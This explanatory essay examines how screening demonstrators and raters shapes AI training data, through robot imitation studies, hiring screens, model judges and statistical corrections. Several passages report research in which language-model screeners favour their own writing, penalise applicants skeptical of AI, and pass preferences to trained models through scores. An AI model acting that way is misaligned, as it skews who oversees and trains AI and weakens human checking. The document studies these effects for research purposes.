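If a company accepts only demonstrators who work smoothly, its data may contain few examples of recovering when something goes wrong. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked a 1 percent sample of DROID, a widely used set of robot demonstrations. Only 3.7 percent of the sampled episodes included a recovery, meaning a return to an earlier, familiar position after something went wrong.

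The researchers then deliberately collected recoveries. They let a partly trained robot attempt a task, and a human operator took over when failure seemed near. The operator first moved the robot back to a familiar position and then completed the step. Trained on five hours of data, including ordinary demonstrations, the robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78 percent of 60 trials. An earlier project had reached 75 percent with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations.

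The two projects used different robots and models, so recoveries may not explain the whole reduction in data. When Hu and colleagues compared methods on their own robot, theirs needed at most half as much data as training on ordinary demonstrations.

This is not a reason to hire clumsy demonstrators, because when a novice drops the shirt and picks it up again, cloning the whole episode teaches the robot to do both. Hu and colleagues kept only the operator's part of each rescue, so the robot learned to recover without imitating the preceding error. The operators also started from the robot's real failures, which even a careful expert might not anticipate.

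Ross and colleagues had proposed a more general form of this idea, called DAgger. The policy runs, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. A data company could do the same with a chatbot by having experts continue from its flawed drafts instead of always starting from scratch. The same experts would then give very different demonstrations, so if demonstrations rarely show recovery from mistakes, the cause may be the instructions more than the screening.

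In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people acted out recoveries with their own hands while a camera recorded their view. This produced more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as operating a robot remotely.

### Skilled and mixed operators

Robot experiments can measure the effect of demonstrators' skill directly, because a simulator records whether the robot succeeded. In an influential early study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people operated a simulated robot remotely and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers classed two of the operators as better, two as adequate and two as worse. A separate dataset came from one experienced operator.

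In one task, the robot had to fit a square nut onto a rod. The table shows the success rates of two kinds of policy, one that uses only the current state and one that also uses recent states.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worse operators | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two adequate operators | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two better operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
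| Better and worse operators | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Better and adequate operators | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

With equal amounts of data, a policy with memory had a success rate 27 percentage points higher when trained on demonstrations from the more skilled pair of demonstrators than on those from the less skilled pair. Adding the less skilled pair's demonstrations to the more skilled pair's raised the success rate of the policy with memory by 7 points but lowered that of the policy without memory by 12. The 7-point gain is uncertain because it comes from three training runs whose results varied by about 6 points.

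Whether to screen out weak operators therefore depends on what replaces their work. The experienced operator's 200 demonstrations were better than 200 from a mixed group, and better than 300 from all six operators. But a company that could get only 100 demonstrations from skilled people might do better to keep the weaker ones too, if its model could use them. Mandlekar and colleagues think the mixed data were harder to learn from because some demonstrations were poor and people solved the task in different ways. The second problem could arise even among equally skilled experts.

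### Choosing people or choosing demonstrations

Because a skilled operator can give a poor demonstration and a novice an excellent one, a developer can collect everyone's work and have software choose the best examples instead of choosing people. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods in *CuraEval*, using the six operators' data and a newer kind of policy. Using all 300 demonstrations of the nut task gave a success rate of 79.7 percent.

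| Demonstrations kept | Random choice | Shortest | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| 225 | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.4% |

Some methods of selecting demonstrations beat random selection, but none was clearly better than keeping them all. The confidence interval for the largest apparent gain ran from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 6.4. Results also depended on how the researchers tested the policies. Keeping only the 225 shortest demonstrations at first seemed to raise the success rate from 76.7 to 86.7 percent, but it lowered the rate from 80.5 to 79.5 percent after the testing procedure changed.

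Selecting demonstrations by length can also favor some operators over others. Of the 75 shortest demonstrations, 60 came from the two better operators and three from the two worse ones, while a random selection would include about 25 from each pair. Yet a policy trained on the shortest demonstrations did no better than one trained on a random selection. The shortest demonstrations may have covered too few situations, which would offset the operators' skill.

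Two methods designed to keep varied movements selected the same number of demonstrations from each skill level, but the policy from one method succeeded 47 percent of the time and the policy from the other 58 percent. The mix of operators therefore did not determine the result.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) report larger benefits in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*. They trained a classifier on a robot's own successful and failed attempts, then used it to filter the human demonstrations. Success rates rose by 15 to 35 points compared with training on all the demonstrations. Their method targets unreliable strategies, so datasets with more of these have more to gain from filtering. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, every demonstration had succeeded.

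*CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the robot's success, and warns that choosing demonstrations by intuitive signs of quality can be worse than choosing them at random. When Xu and colleagues implemented this method, it reached 82.0 percent with 225 demonstrations, again not clearly better than using all the demonstrations.

A third option is to keep every demonstrator but give more weight to the work of skilled ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates each demonstrator's expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates were off by less than 0.004 when true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When everyone's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15, the typical error was about 0.1, as large as the expertise itself, and the method labeled too many poor demonstrations as good. Further training corrected most of those labels.

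Filtering and weighting are easier to reverse than hiring screens. A developer that keeps the original data can undo a bad filter or weighting, but it has no demonstrations from people it never hired.

### How a policy can beat its demonstrators

A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its best demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three models to predict the next move in online chess games, one using only players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone they had imitated, but the third did not surpass its players.

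Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. A model trained on their games may therefore give a sound move more probability than any particular blunder. Choosing the likeliest move works like a majority vote among the players. A low sampling temperature, which favors the likeliest moves, is essential because a model that reproduces the players' mix of moves exactly can do no better than the best of them.

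The researchers suggest that the third model failed to improve because its players' moves were less varied. Players in the 1500 dataset did choose more similar moves in common positions than those in the 1000 dataset, but three datasets are too few to settle the question. The researchers also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond any human expert.

The same arithmetic applies to demonstrators who write answers. Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions about the town's noise rules, and each is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is:

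10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

If five demonstrators are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a policy that imitates all five and always gives the most likely answer would be right 68 percent of the time. If all five make identical errors, perhaps because they learned the rules from the same outdated leaflet, the policy would be right only 60 percent of the time. With 101 demonstrators, it would be right about 98 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but still only 60 percent if they were identical.

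A screen that admits similar people can lose this gain even if those people are more accurate. If the five new people make identical errors, each must be right more than 68 percent of the time before the policy improves. Testing each person's accuracy would not reveal the loss. The hiring experiments on AI interviews don't reveal it either, because they compared how well people did later but not whether they made the same mistakes.

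Taking the majority answer can also reduce accuracy. If five people are each right 40 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. This could happen with a rule that most people misunderstand.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors on the rest, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. It could do so because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the errors were spread over many different answers.

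Real people often share misconceptions, so the researchers also tested specialists. Even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The paper proves that a model trained on two experts can beat both only if the one who is better on a topic tends to supply more of the examples on it. A data company that gives tasks to whoever replies first, as some of Mercor's projects did, may weaken this link between skill and number of examples, even if its specialists are excellent.

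A model can sometimes combine facts that no single expert knew together. In experiments, models correctly answered 34 percent of questions that required this, and over 60 percent when they wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing method answered 20 percent correctly. These were small models learning artificial facts, so the experiments are better evidence for why variety among experts helps than for how much it would help a current chatbot.

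### Who defines a good professional answer

Professional work rarely has a test as clear as the result of a chess game, so the people who write the examples and rubrics help define what counts as skill. OpenAI's researchers also helped define it when they graded sample answers from people applying to work on InstructGPT.

Choosing demonstrators starts with choosing which occupations to include. GDPval, a test of professional tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations and draws on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. That experience qualifies them well to judge whether work meets current professional standards, but selecting for it excludes newcomers, who may use different tools or better remember what confuses a beginner.

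Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows how unevenly tests of AI systems cover different occupations. The company had a language model match questions from 29 tests, including its own APEX tests, to a US government list of occupations and tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task that matched five or more questions. The tests covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Lawyers' tasks had heavy coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks had almost none, although AI could affect the work of all three to a similar degree.

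Mercor selected the tests, left out those that current models do easily and limited the number from each field, so the exact counts are provisional. Tests are also not the same as training data, but developers have reason to improve what they can measure, and Mercor recruits experts for both. If a laboratory learns what good legal work is only from lawyers, its model may learn to write an impressive analysis but not to file the document the way a clerk needs.

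The next choice is which members of an occupation to include. Screens that favor prestigious degrees and fluent speech, as some of Mercor's do, may admit people who share teachers, textbooks and a preferred way of organizing an answer. If a client complains about a neighbor's barking dog, one lawyer might cite the noise rules and set a deadline, while an equally competent one might advise the client to speak to the neighbor first. If the screen favors schools that teach the first approach, the model will learn that approach as the normal way to help.

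### Experts and everyone else

Accuracy can still matter much more than variety. Suppose five tax advisers from the same school are each right 90 percent of the time and make identical errors. A policy that imitates them will be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if it imitated five laypeople who are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent errors. For most technical questions, a screen that reliably finds experts is therefore worth some loss of variety. But if the five advisers made independent errors, the policy would be right 99 percent of the time, so a company gains most by setting a high standard of knowledge and then looking for people who learned their field in different places.

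This argument holds only if the screen measures knowledge of the subject. A degree or a polished interview is only an indirect sign of that knowledge, and experts have their own biases. The medical experts mentioned earlier, for example, sometimes read into a text what they already knew. A layperson might better demonstrate a task that requires reporting only what a document says.

On other questions, the relevant knowledge comes from experience rather than formal training. Munir and colleagues cite research in which men's judgments of a street's safety missed the risks that women experienced there. They also cite a survey in which Black and female respondents placed more importance on values associated with responsible AI than people who build AI did. A credential screen could remove the people who know most about such matters.

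Many professional answers call for both expertise and a sense of how people will react. A lawyer can check whether a note to a neighbor about a barking dog states the noise rules correctly, but people who have received such notes may know better whether it will start a feud. A company could have lawyers write the legal part and neighbors revise the tone, and it would need to screen each group differently.

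## When AI systems choose the people who train their successors

Much screening software now runs on language models, which were trained partly on the work of people who passed earlier screening. This could create a loop in which a model scores applicants, those who pass write demonstrations and rate answers, a laboratory trains a new model on that data, and the new model scores the next applicants. If each model favors applicants who answer as it would, a quirk in one model could persist or grow in later ones.

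The evidence for each step varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Software scores people who apply to train AI | Data companies describe it themselves |
| The scoring model favors text or attitudes like its own | Experiments with résumés show it, but not for AI trainers |
| The people admitted change the next model | Training experiments show it, often with modest effects |
| The next model scores later applicants | Likely as companies update their software, but undocumented |
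| Small preferences build up over several rounds | Conjecture |

### What models reward in an application

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chatbots were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and picked one as the stronger. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the larger models favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 percent of the time and the person's 9 percent.

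Much of this effect may be a preference for machine-polished text in general rather than self-preference. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference for its own over either of theirs. Some of the machine-polished text may also be better, although the models often chose their own summary even when human judges preferred the original. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its gap from 82 to 61 points. Letting two small models with little self-preference vote alongside it reduced the gap to 30.

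The effect is much smaller when every applicant uses AI and the screening model sees a whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they saw only the letters, the most favored model's letters scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. With the CV included, models favored their own letters by at most 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own.

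To test whether this could change who gets a job, the researchers gave letters by one model to the 25 stronger candidates for each job and letters by another to the 25 weaker candidates. In the worst combination, about 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their places because of which model wrote the letters. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more.

Nearly all the differences between writers came from measurable features, such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. The screening models could therefore favor their own writing without recognizing it. People who naturally write in the same style might benefit too, but the experiment included no letters written by people.

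A preference for certain attitudes could matter more for training than a preference for certain prose. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to express different attitudes toward AI. The skeptical version was constructive and professional, and emphasized checking AI output and keeping people in charge. All seven models tested preferred every other version to it, including one that never mentioned AI. The skeptical version lost by 6 to 62 percentage points. However, the models did not consistently prefer an enthusiastic applicant to one who used AI pragmatically, and the effects were limited when the applicants' qualifications also differed.

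An applicant who insists on checking a chatbot's claims may be the rater who would notice that a note about a barking dog cites a nonexistent noise rule. If a screen rejects such people, the next model could learn from raters who trust chatbots too easily. Mao and colleagues propose a similar loop for companies, in which AI screening produces boards that delegate too much to AI. But they tested this with models playing the board members, which is weak evidence about how people would behave.

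### Applicants who use AI too

Applicants can adapt to the software, which makes their written applications less informative. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an AI tool for writing cover letters that Freelancer.com gave to some workers. The tool made letters more closely tailored to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and employers started relying more on work histories. More generally, *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proves under its assumptions that as people's ability to manipulate their applications varies more widely, even the best scoring rule gains almost nothing from what they report.

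Data companies have good reason to rely on live interviews, supervised tests or past work, which is the basis for Amazon's Masters status. Live interviews are harder to fake than résumés, but an applicant might still read a chatbot's answers from a second device.

Someone who gets in this way may also use a chatbot for the work itself. The next model would then learn directly from an existing model's text, even if the screening software did not favor writing like its own output. Data companies forbid chatbots on the job, but a screen that rewards AI-polished résumés could make their use more common by admitting people who are used to them. How often this happens is unknown.

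### Checking people's work against a model

The loop can also operate through quality checks after hiring, if a company judges people's work against a model's. *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of features mentioned in car advertisements, is a clear example. The researchers had a language model repeat the work of 44 annotators on 5,440 records. They had planned to flag only people who agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators, but too few records overlapped between annotators for this rule to flag anyone. They then removed two annotators based only on their disagreement with the model.

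The decision seems justified, because manual review confirmed that both had misread the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. But the researchers also replaced the 30 affected records with the model's answers, and overall agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. The replacement was bound to raise agreement, so the increase is not evidence that the data improved.

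Other projects use models to decide where people should look. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared two rounds of human ratings of Hindi and Thai translations. The rounds hardly agreed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more with one than with the other. The paper suggests using such gaps to find problems worth investigating. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset for comparing news stories, used a model to check annotators' written explanations. The paper took an appeal rate below 10 percent as a sign that the checks worked, though annotators may have thought an appeal was not worth the effort.

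These checks are useful when there is a right answer. On matters of taste, they screen out people who disagree with the current model, which brings the next model's training data closer to the current model's taste. Comparing raters with each other can also miss a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction, but they have not yet tested this.

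Using several models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If every pair had that correlation and the judges were equally accurate, averaging their scores would reduce random error only as much as averaging the scores of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

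Some developers let a model choose between outputs instead of asking people. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model judge's score as the true reward plus a bias, such as one toward long or confident answers. As with a skewed pool of raters, collecting more judgments does not remove this bias, but developers can use a smaller set of human choices to estimate and correct it. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), this correction worked better than simply mixing human and AI choices.

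An AI judge can also favor models trained on text like its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained small models on each set of answers, and used the three large models to judge the results. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, each gave the model trained on its own answers a win rate 24 to 28 percent above the two judges' average. With GPT-4o and Llama as judges, the difference was close to zero. A judge's preferences can pass to a model through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave judges a favorite animal and had them score lists of numbers or invented words. Training on those scores slightly shifted the model's preference toward that animal in some settings.

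### A worked example of the loop

Simple arithmetic can show when a model's preference for people similar to itself would make one of its quirks last in its successors. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose applicants' taste for warmth in notes follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the current model's taste is m. The screener admits a person with taste x with probability exp(−(x − m)²/2). Someone exactly like the model always gets in, and other people's chances fall with their distance from it. Multiplying this probability by the applicants' distribution gives the shape of the admitted group's distribution:

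exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(x − m)²/2) ∝ exp(−(x − m/2)²)

The tastes of the people admitted follow a normal distribution with mean m/2 and variance 1/2, where m is the screening model's own taste. If the next model adopts the average taste of the people admitted, a model that starts at 2 will have successors at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Fresh applicants pull the average back toward 0, even though every screener favors people like itself.

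The people admitted are still less diverse than the applicants. When m reaches 0, only 0.5 percent of those admitted are more than two points from the average, compared with 4.6 percent of applicants. The variance stays at 1/2 from round to round because each round begins with new applicants.

The quirk can last longer, or grow, under other assumptions. Each row below starts with a model at 2.

| What changes | Next model's taste | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
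|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | m/2 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Applicants' average moves 80% of the way to the model's taste | 0.9m | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| 80% of the data are old and match the current model | 0.9m | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Applicants' average moves all the way | m | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The screener prefers people 0.5 warmer than the model | (m + 0.5)/2 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| Applicants move all the way and the screener prefers people 0.5 warmer | m + 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |

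Old data slow the return to 0 but do not prevent it. A screener that favors warmer people causes a shift that settles at 0.5. The shift grows without limit only in the last row, because applicants keep adapting to a screener that always favors slightly more warmth.

Applicants who adapt to the screening affect the training data only if they also change how they work. Someone who acts warm in an interview but later rates notes by their own taste leaves the data unchanged. The penalty for skepticism about AI could be a preference that always runs in the same direction, but nobody has tracked it over several rounds.

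The example also assumes that a model copies its trainers' average. Preference-based training can exaggerate small majorities, as the earlier calculation with β showed. If training doubled the admitted group's distance from 0, the quirk would persist even with fresh applicants, and more than doubling it would make the quirk grow.

### The same people left out everywhere

Even without a feedback loop, companies that use similar screens could all reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

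The researchers also had 20 models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and compared some of the scores with ratings the researchers had made themselves. The models' differences from those ratings were strongly correlated with one another. The correlation probably somewhat overstates how similar the models' errors are, because an error in a human rating would make every model appear wrong in the same direction.

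They then simulated 20 employers hiring for the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings were random and independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of models, about 20 percent got none. If they all used the same model, 75 percent would get none. Some of the people left out were presumably poor candidates, so not all of this exclusion is a mistake.

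A shared screen can also lead to worse hiring overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same group. Each firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that makes fewer errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with an independent ranking it would often get that ranking's first choice.

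Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy above the human evaluators' at which each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. Second, the firm that chooses last must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking.

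The loss can be tiny. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. In one standard model of ranking errors, a human evaluator might put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent. Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, but the average total value of the two people hired falls from 2.48 to 2.47. A much more accurate algorithm would raise the total.

Later work puts a bound on the possible damage. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that when each firm chooses its ranking in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of rankings would achieve. This holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens if rankings are systematically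 biased, for example against capable people who are skeptical of AI. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better by accounting for the fact that their competitors see the same scores than by simply following the scores.

Shared screening also has some advantages for applicants. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model. The strongest applicants received offers from many employers and could choose among them. Employers got the best hires when they used the newest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike.

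These theories are about the quality of the people hired, but AI training also depends on their opinions. If every laboratory's suppliers reject the same kind of person, users may not find that person's perspective by switching chatbots.

There will probably be less uniformity than this suggests. Laboratories buy from several vendors, which recruit in different places and give different tests, so a person one vendor rejects may work for another. Laboratories also write their own instructions and choose how strongly training follows the raters, so the same raters can help produce quite different models.

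Community Alignment found that existing models lean toward similar values, but this is not good evidence of shared screening, because the models also learned from much of the same text. To show that screening contributes, researchers would need to know which applicants several vendors had rejected and how those people would have judged the same answers.

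## Measuring and correcting the effects of screening

Before correcting a pool of raters, a developer must decide whom the pool should match. For a chatbot that writes notes to neighbors about barking dogs, the target could be the people who ask for the notes, the neighbors who receive them, the country's citizens, or experienced mediators. This choice is a matter of judgment, but once it is made, the developer can use statistics to measure how much the pool differs from the target.

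### Whose judgment should count

Supporters of representative pools point out that a widely used chatbot affects people who did not help design it. Raters who decide what counts as fair or offensive have some power over everyone else, and an unrepresentative pool gives that power to the people who passed an interview. Sana and colleagues treat this as a governance problem, so they borrowed their method from citizens' assemblies.

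*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training models to predict how people's preferences divide, defines the true preference as the average over annotators drawn at random from the population. If a share p of people prefer one answer, the share among m randomly drawn raters is an unbiased estimate of p, with variance p(1 − p)/m. Screening makes the sample non-random, so adding raters no longer guarantees a better estimate.

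Others would let a written specification define the behavior and hire skilled raters to apply it. They argue that the developer answers for the product and should therefore decide how it behaves. OpenAI's InstructGPT team took a similar view, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences" as researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes that passage and adds that a company's reputation is at stake in how its model talks, and that clear ownership of the decisions leaves someone responsible for any harm. People can also criticize a written specification, which they can't do with the unstated tastes of thousands of raters.

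*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends collecting judgments separately for different kinds of question, because each side is more convincing on some questions than on others.

| Question | Whose judgment counts | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The developer's | People who reproduce the developer's taste |
| Is this medication dose correct? | That of people who know the facts | Experts |
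| Is this word offensive? | The community's | A sample of the community |
| Should the chatbot take sides in a political controversy? | The public's | A random or representative panel |

Screening raters for agreement with the developer makes sense for the chatbot's tone but defeats the purpose of a public panel. A developer that advertises public input while removing raters who disagree with it may appear to have shared responsibility when it has not.

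Raters still have influence when they follow a specification. InstructGPT's labelers had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but had to guess whether to apply company policy, their community's standards or their own. The public can also write the specification, as about 1,000 Americans did for the principles that Sana and colleagues used in testing, but the same question then arises about how those people were selected.

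Matching the population's proportions is not always the right aim. If 2 percent of people have had a neighbor threaten them, a proportional panel of 50 would include only one such person. A developer who wants to know how a note could frighten someone should recruit several.

### Keeping records at every stage

The cheapest way for a company to learn about the people it turns away is to have every applicant compare a few pairs of notes before screening begins. The company then records who starts the interview, finishes it, passes, accepts work and later loses that work, along with the reason for each exit.

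Suppose 2,000 people apply and 200 pass. If passing were unrelated to a preference for formality, the average preference among those 200 would typically differ from the average among all 2,000 by about 0.07 standard deviations. A shift of 0.35, as in the earlier example of an interview with a weak link to formality, would be obvious. The records would also show whether the shift arose when people dropped out or when software scored them.

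Applicants may choose the note they think the company wants, so the company should promise to keep these answers away from the people and software that do the selecting. The records also leave out everyone who never applied. To check for that gap, a company could ask its raters some questions from a national survey and compare their answers with the national results. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten methods for handling the same problem in genetics, where volunteers for health studies tend to be healthier and wealthier than the public. It warns that selection bias may be present even when a check finds none.

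Published datasets rarely come with such records. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24 percent of tasks. They found no evidence that a responsible-research checklist, introduced at major language-technology conferences in 2022, substantially improved reporting right away. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets do not reliably identify which rater made each choice and often lack detailed logs of how tasks reached raters. Without rater identities, nobody outside the company can apply most of the corrections below.

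### Admitting some rejected applicants at random

A company could find out how rejected applicants would have worked by admitting a random 5 percent of them, since a few questions at the start cannot show this. Researchers did something similar when they let learner drivers who had failed the theory test take the practical one. The admitted applicants would get the same tasks, instructions and pay as everyone else, and project leaders would not know who they were. The company could then compare their accuracy, consistency and taste with those of the people who passed the screening.

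Admitting some rejected applicants at random also lets the company correct for the effects of screening. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 pass, and the company admits 45 of the 900 who failed, chosen at random. Each of the 45 represents 20 rejected applicants, so the company counts their answers 20 times. The combined average is an unbiased estimate for all 1,000 applicants, whatever the reasons for rejection, and is about as accurate as a random sample of 55 people. In the earlier example, the average of those who passed was only about as accurate as a random sample of eight.

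Precise comparisons take more people. If 60 percent of those who passed and 50 percent of those who failed preferred the friendly note, a company would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from one choice per person. It could use fewer people by having each judge many pairs, or it could combine results from several projects. Where errors could be dangerous, as with medical answers, it could use the rejected applicants' work for measurement but not for training.

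This method misses people who quit before the company made a decision. The company could offer a random sample of them a short, paid rating task with no interview. Some would decline, but the answers of those who accepted would be better evidence than their résumés, which barely predicted who finished micro1's interview.

### Recruiting to match the target

A company can divide the target population into groups, or *strata*, and recruit a set number from each instead of repairing an unbalanced pool afterwards. Zhang and colleagues balanced Community Alignment by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited the 15,000 participants in their separate survey to match each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States.

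Meeting several quotas at once is harder when the raters have already joined. Sana and colleagues drew the largest panel that could match the US population on seven traits to within a tenth of each target share, but it left out nine of every ten available raters. Planning the quotas before recruiting would avoid much of that waste.

Employers have less freedom than pollsters to select people by demographic group. US law generally forbids hiring by race or sex, and OpenAI gave legal reasons for not selecting InstructGPT's labelers by demographic criteria. The rules differ between countries and may differ for contractors. A company can still advertise in more places, offer interviews in more languages, or hire for knowledge that a task requires, such as familiarity with a dialect. It can also commission a survey company to collect judgments from research participants.

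Quotas do not correct for selection within each group. If a company hires 50 men and 50 women through the same AI interview, the pool is balanced by sex, but the men and women in it were all selected for speaking well to software.

### Weighting the people who got in

A company that already has its data can count some people's judgments more than others'. *Inverse-probability weighting* gives each person a weight of:

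w = 1 / (probability that someone with their recorded traits gets in)

In the earlier example of two equal-sized groups of applicants, 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second passed. The weights are 1/0.3, or 3.33, and 1/0.2, or 5, so each passing member of the second group counts 1.5 times as much as one from the first.

*Post-stratification* needs only the makeup of the target and of the pool. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target divided by its share of the pool. Returning the 60/40 pool to 50/50 takes a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, for the larger group and 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, for the smaller, again a ratio of 1.5. Support for the note that suggests coffee then falls from 51.2 percent in the selected pool to 49 percent, the same as among the applicants.

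Weighting makes estimates less precise because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a measure of this cost, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 100 raters are split 60/40 and weighted so that each group counts for half, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 104.2. The effective sample size is 100²/104.2, or 96, so the correction reduces it only slightly. If the smaller group has only five members, each of them needs a weight of 10. The squares then add up to 526, and the effective sample size falls to 19.

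| Smaller group's share of the pool | Weight per member to reach half | Effective sample kept |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 96% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 64% |
| 10% | 5 | 36% |
| 5% | 10 | 19% |
| 0% | None possible | Not applicable |

In the 5 percent case, each of the five people controls a tenth of the result. Having them rate thousands more notes would measure their own tastes more precisely but barely improve the estimate for their group. Analysts often cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the bias.

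Kish's formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If shared working conditions gave the errors of 100 equally weighted raters an average correlation of 0.05, their average rating would be only as precise as that of about 17 independent raters, and weighting could not fix this.

Weighting cannot make up for groups that are entirely missing from the sample. Barry and colleagues give the example of health studies that miss people who are homeless or severely ill. A more complex method, *multilevel regression and post-stratification*, predicts the answers of each narrow group, such as young women with degrees in one region, and then combines the predictions in proportion to each group's share of the population. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains that this lets analysts use more traits than ordinary weighting does, though they need good census data. The method can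 estimate the answers of a group with no raters, but only by assuming that the group resembles others in ways the model captures.

### How well weighting has worked

Eckman and colleagues applied post-stratification to their simulated tweet labels. In the dataset that had lost half of the easily offended group's labels, they restored the balance by copying each of that group's remaining labels once. Models trained on the adjusted data predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as models trained on the balanced original. The adjustment did not clearly improve predictions about hate speech overall, although it seemed to help with tweets that people disagreed about.

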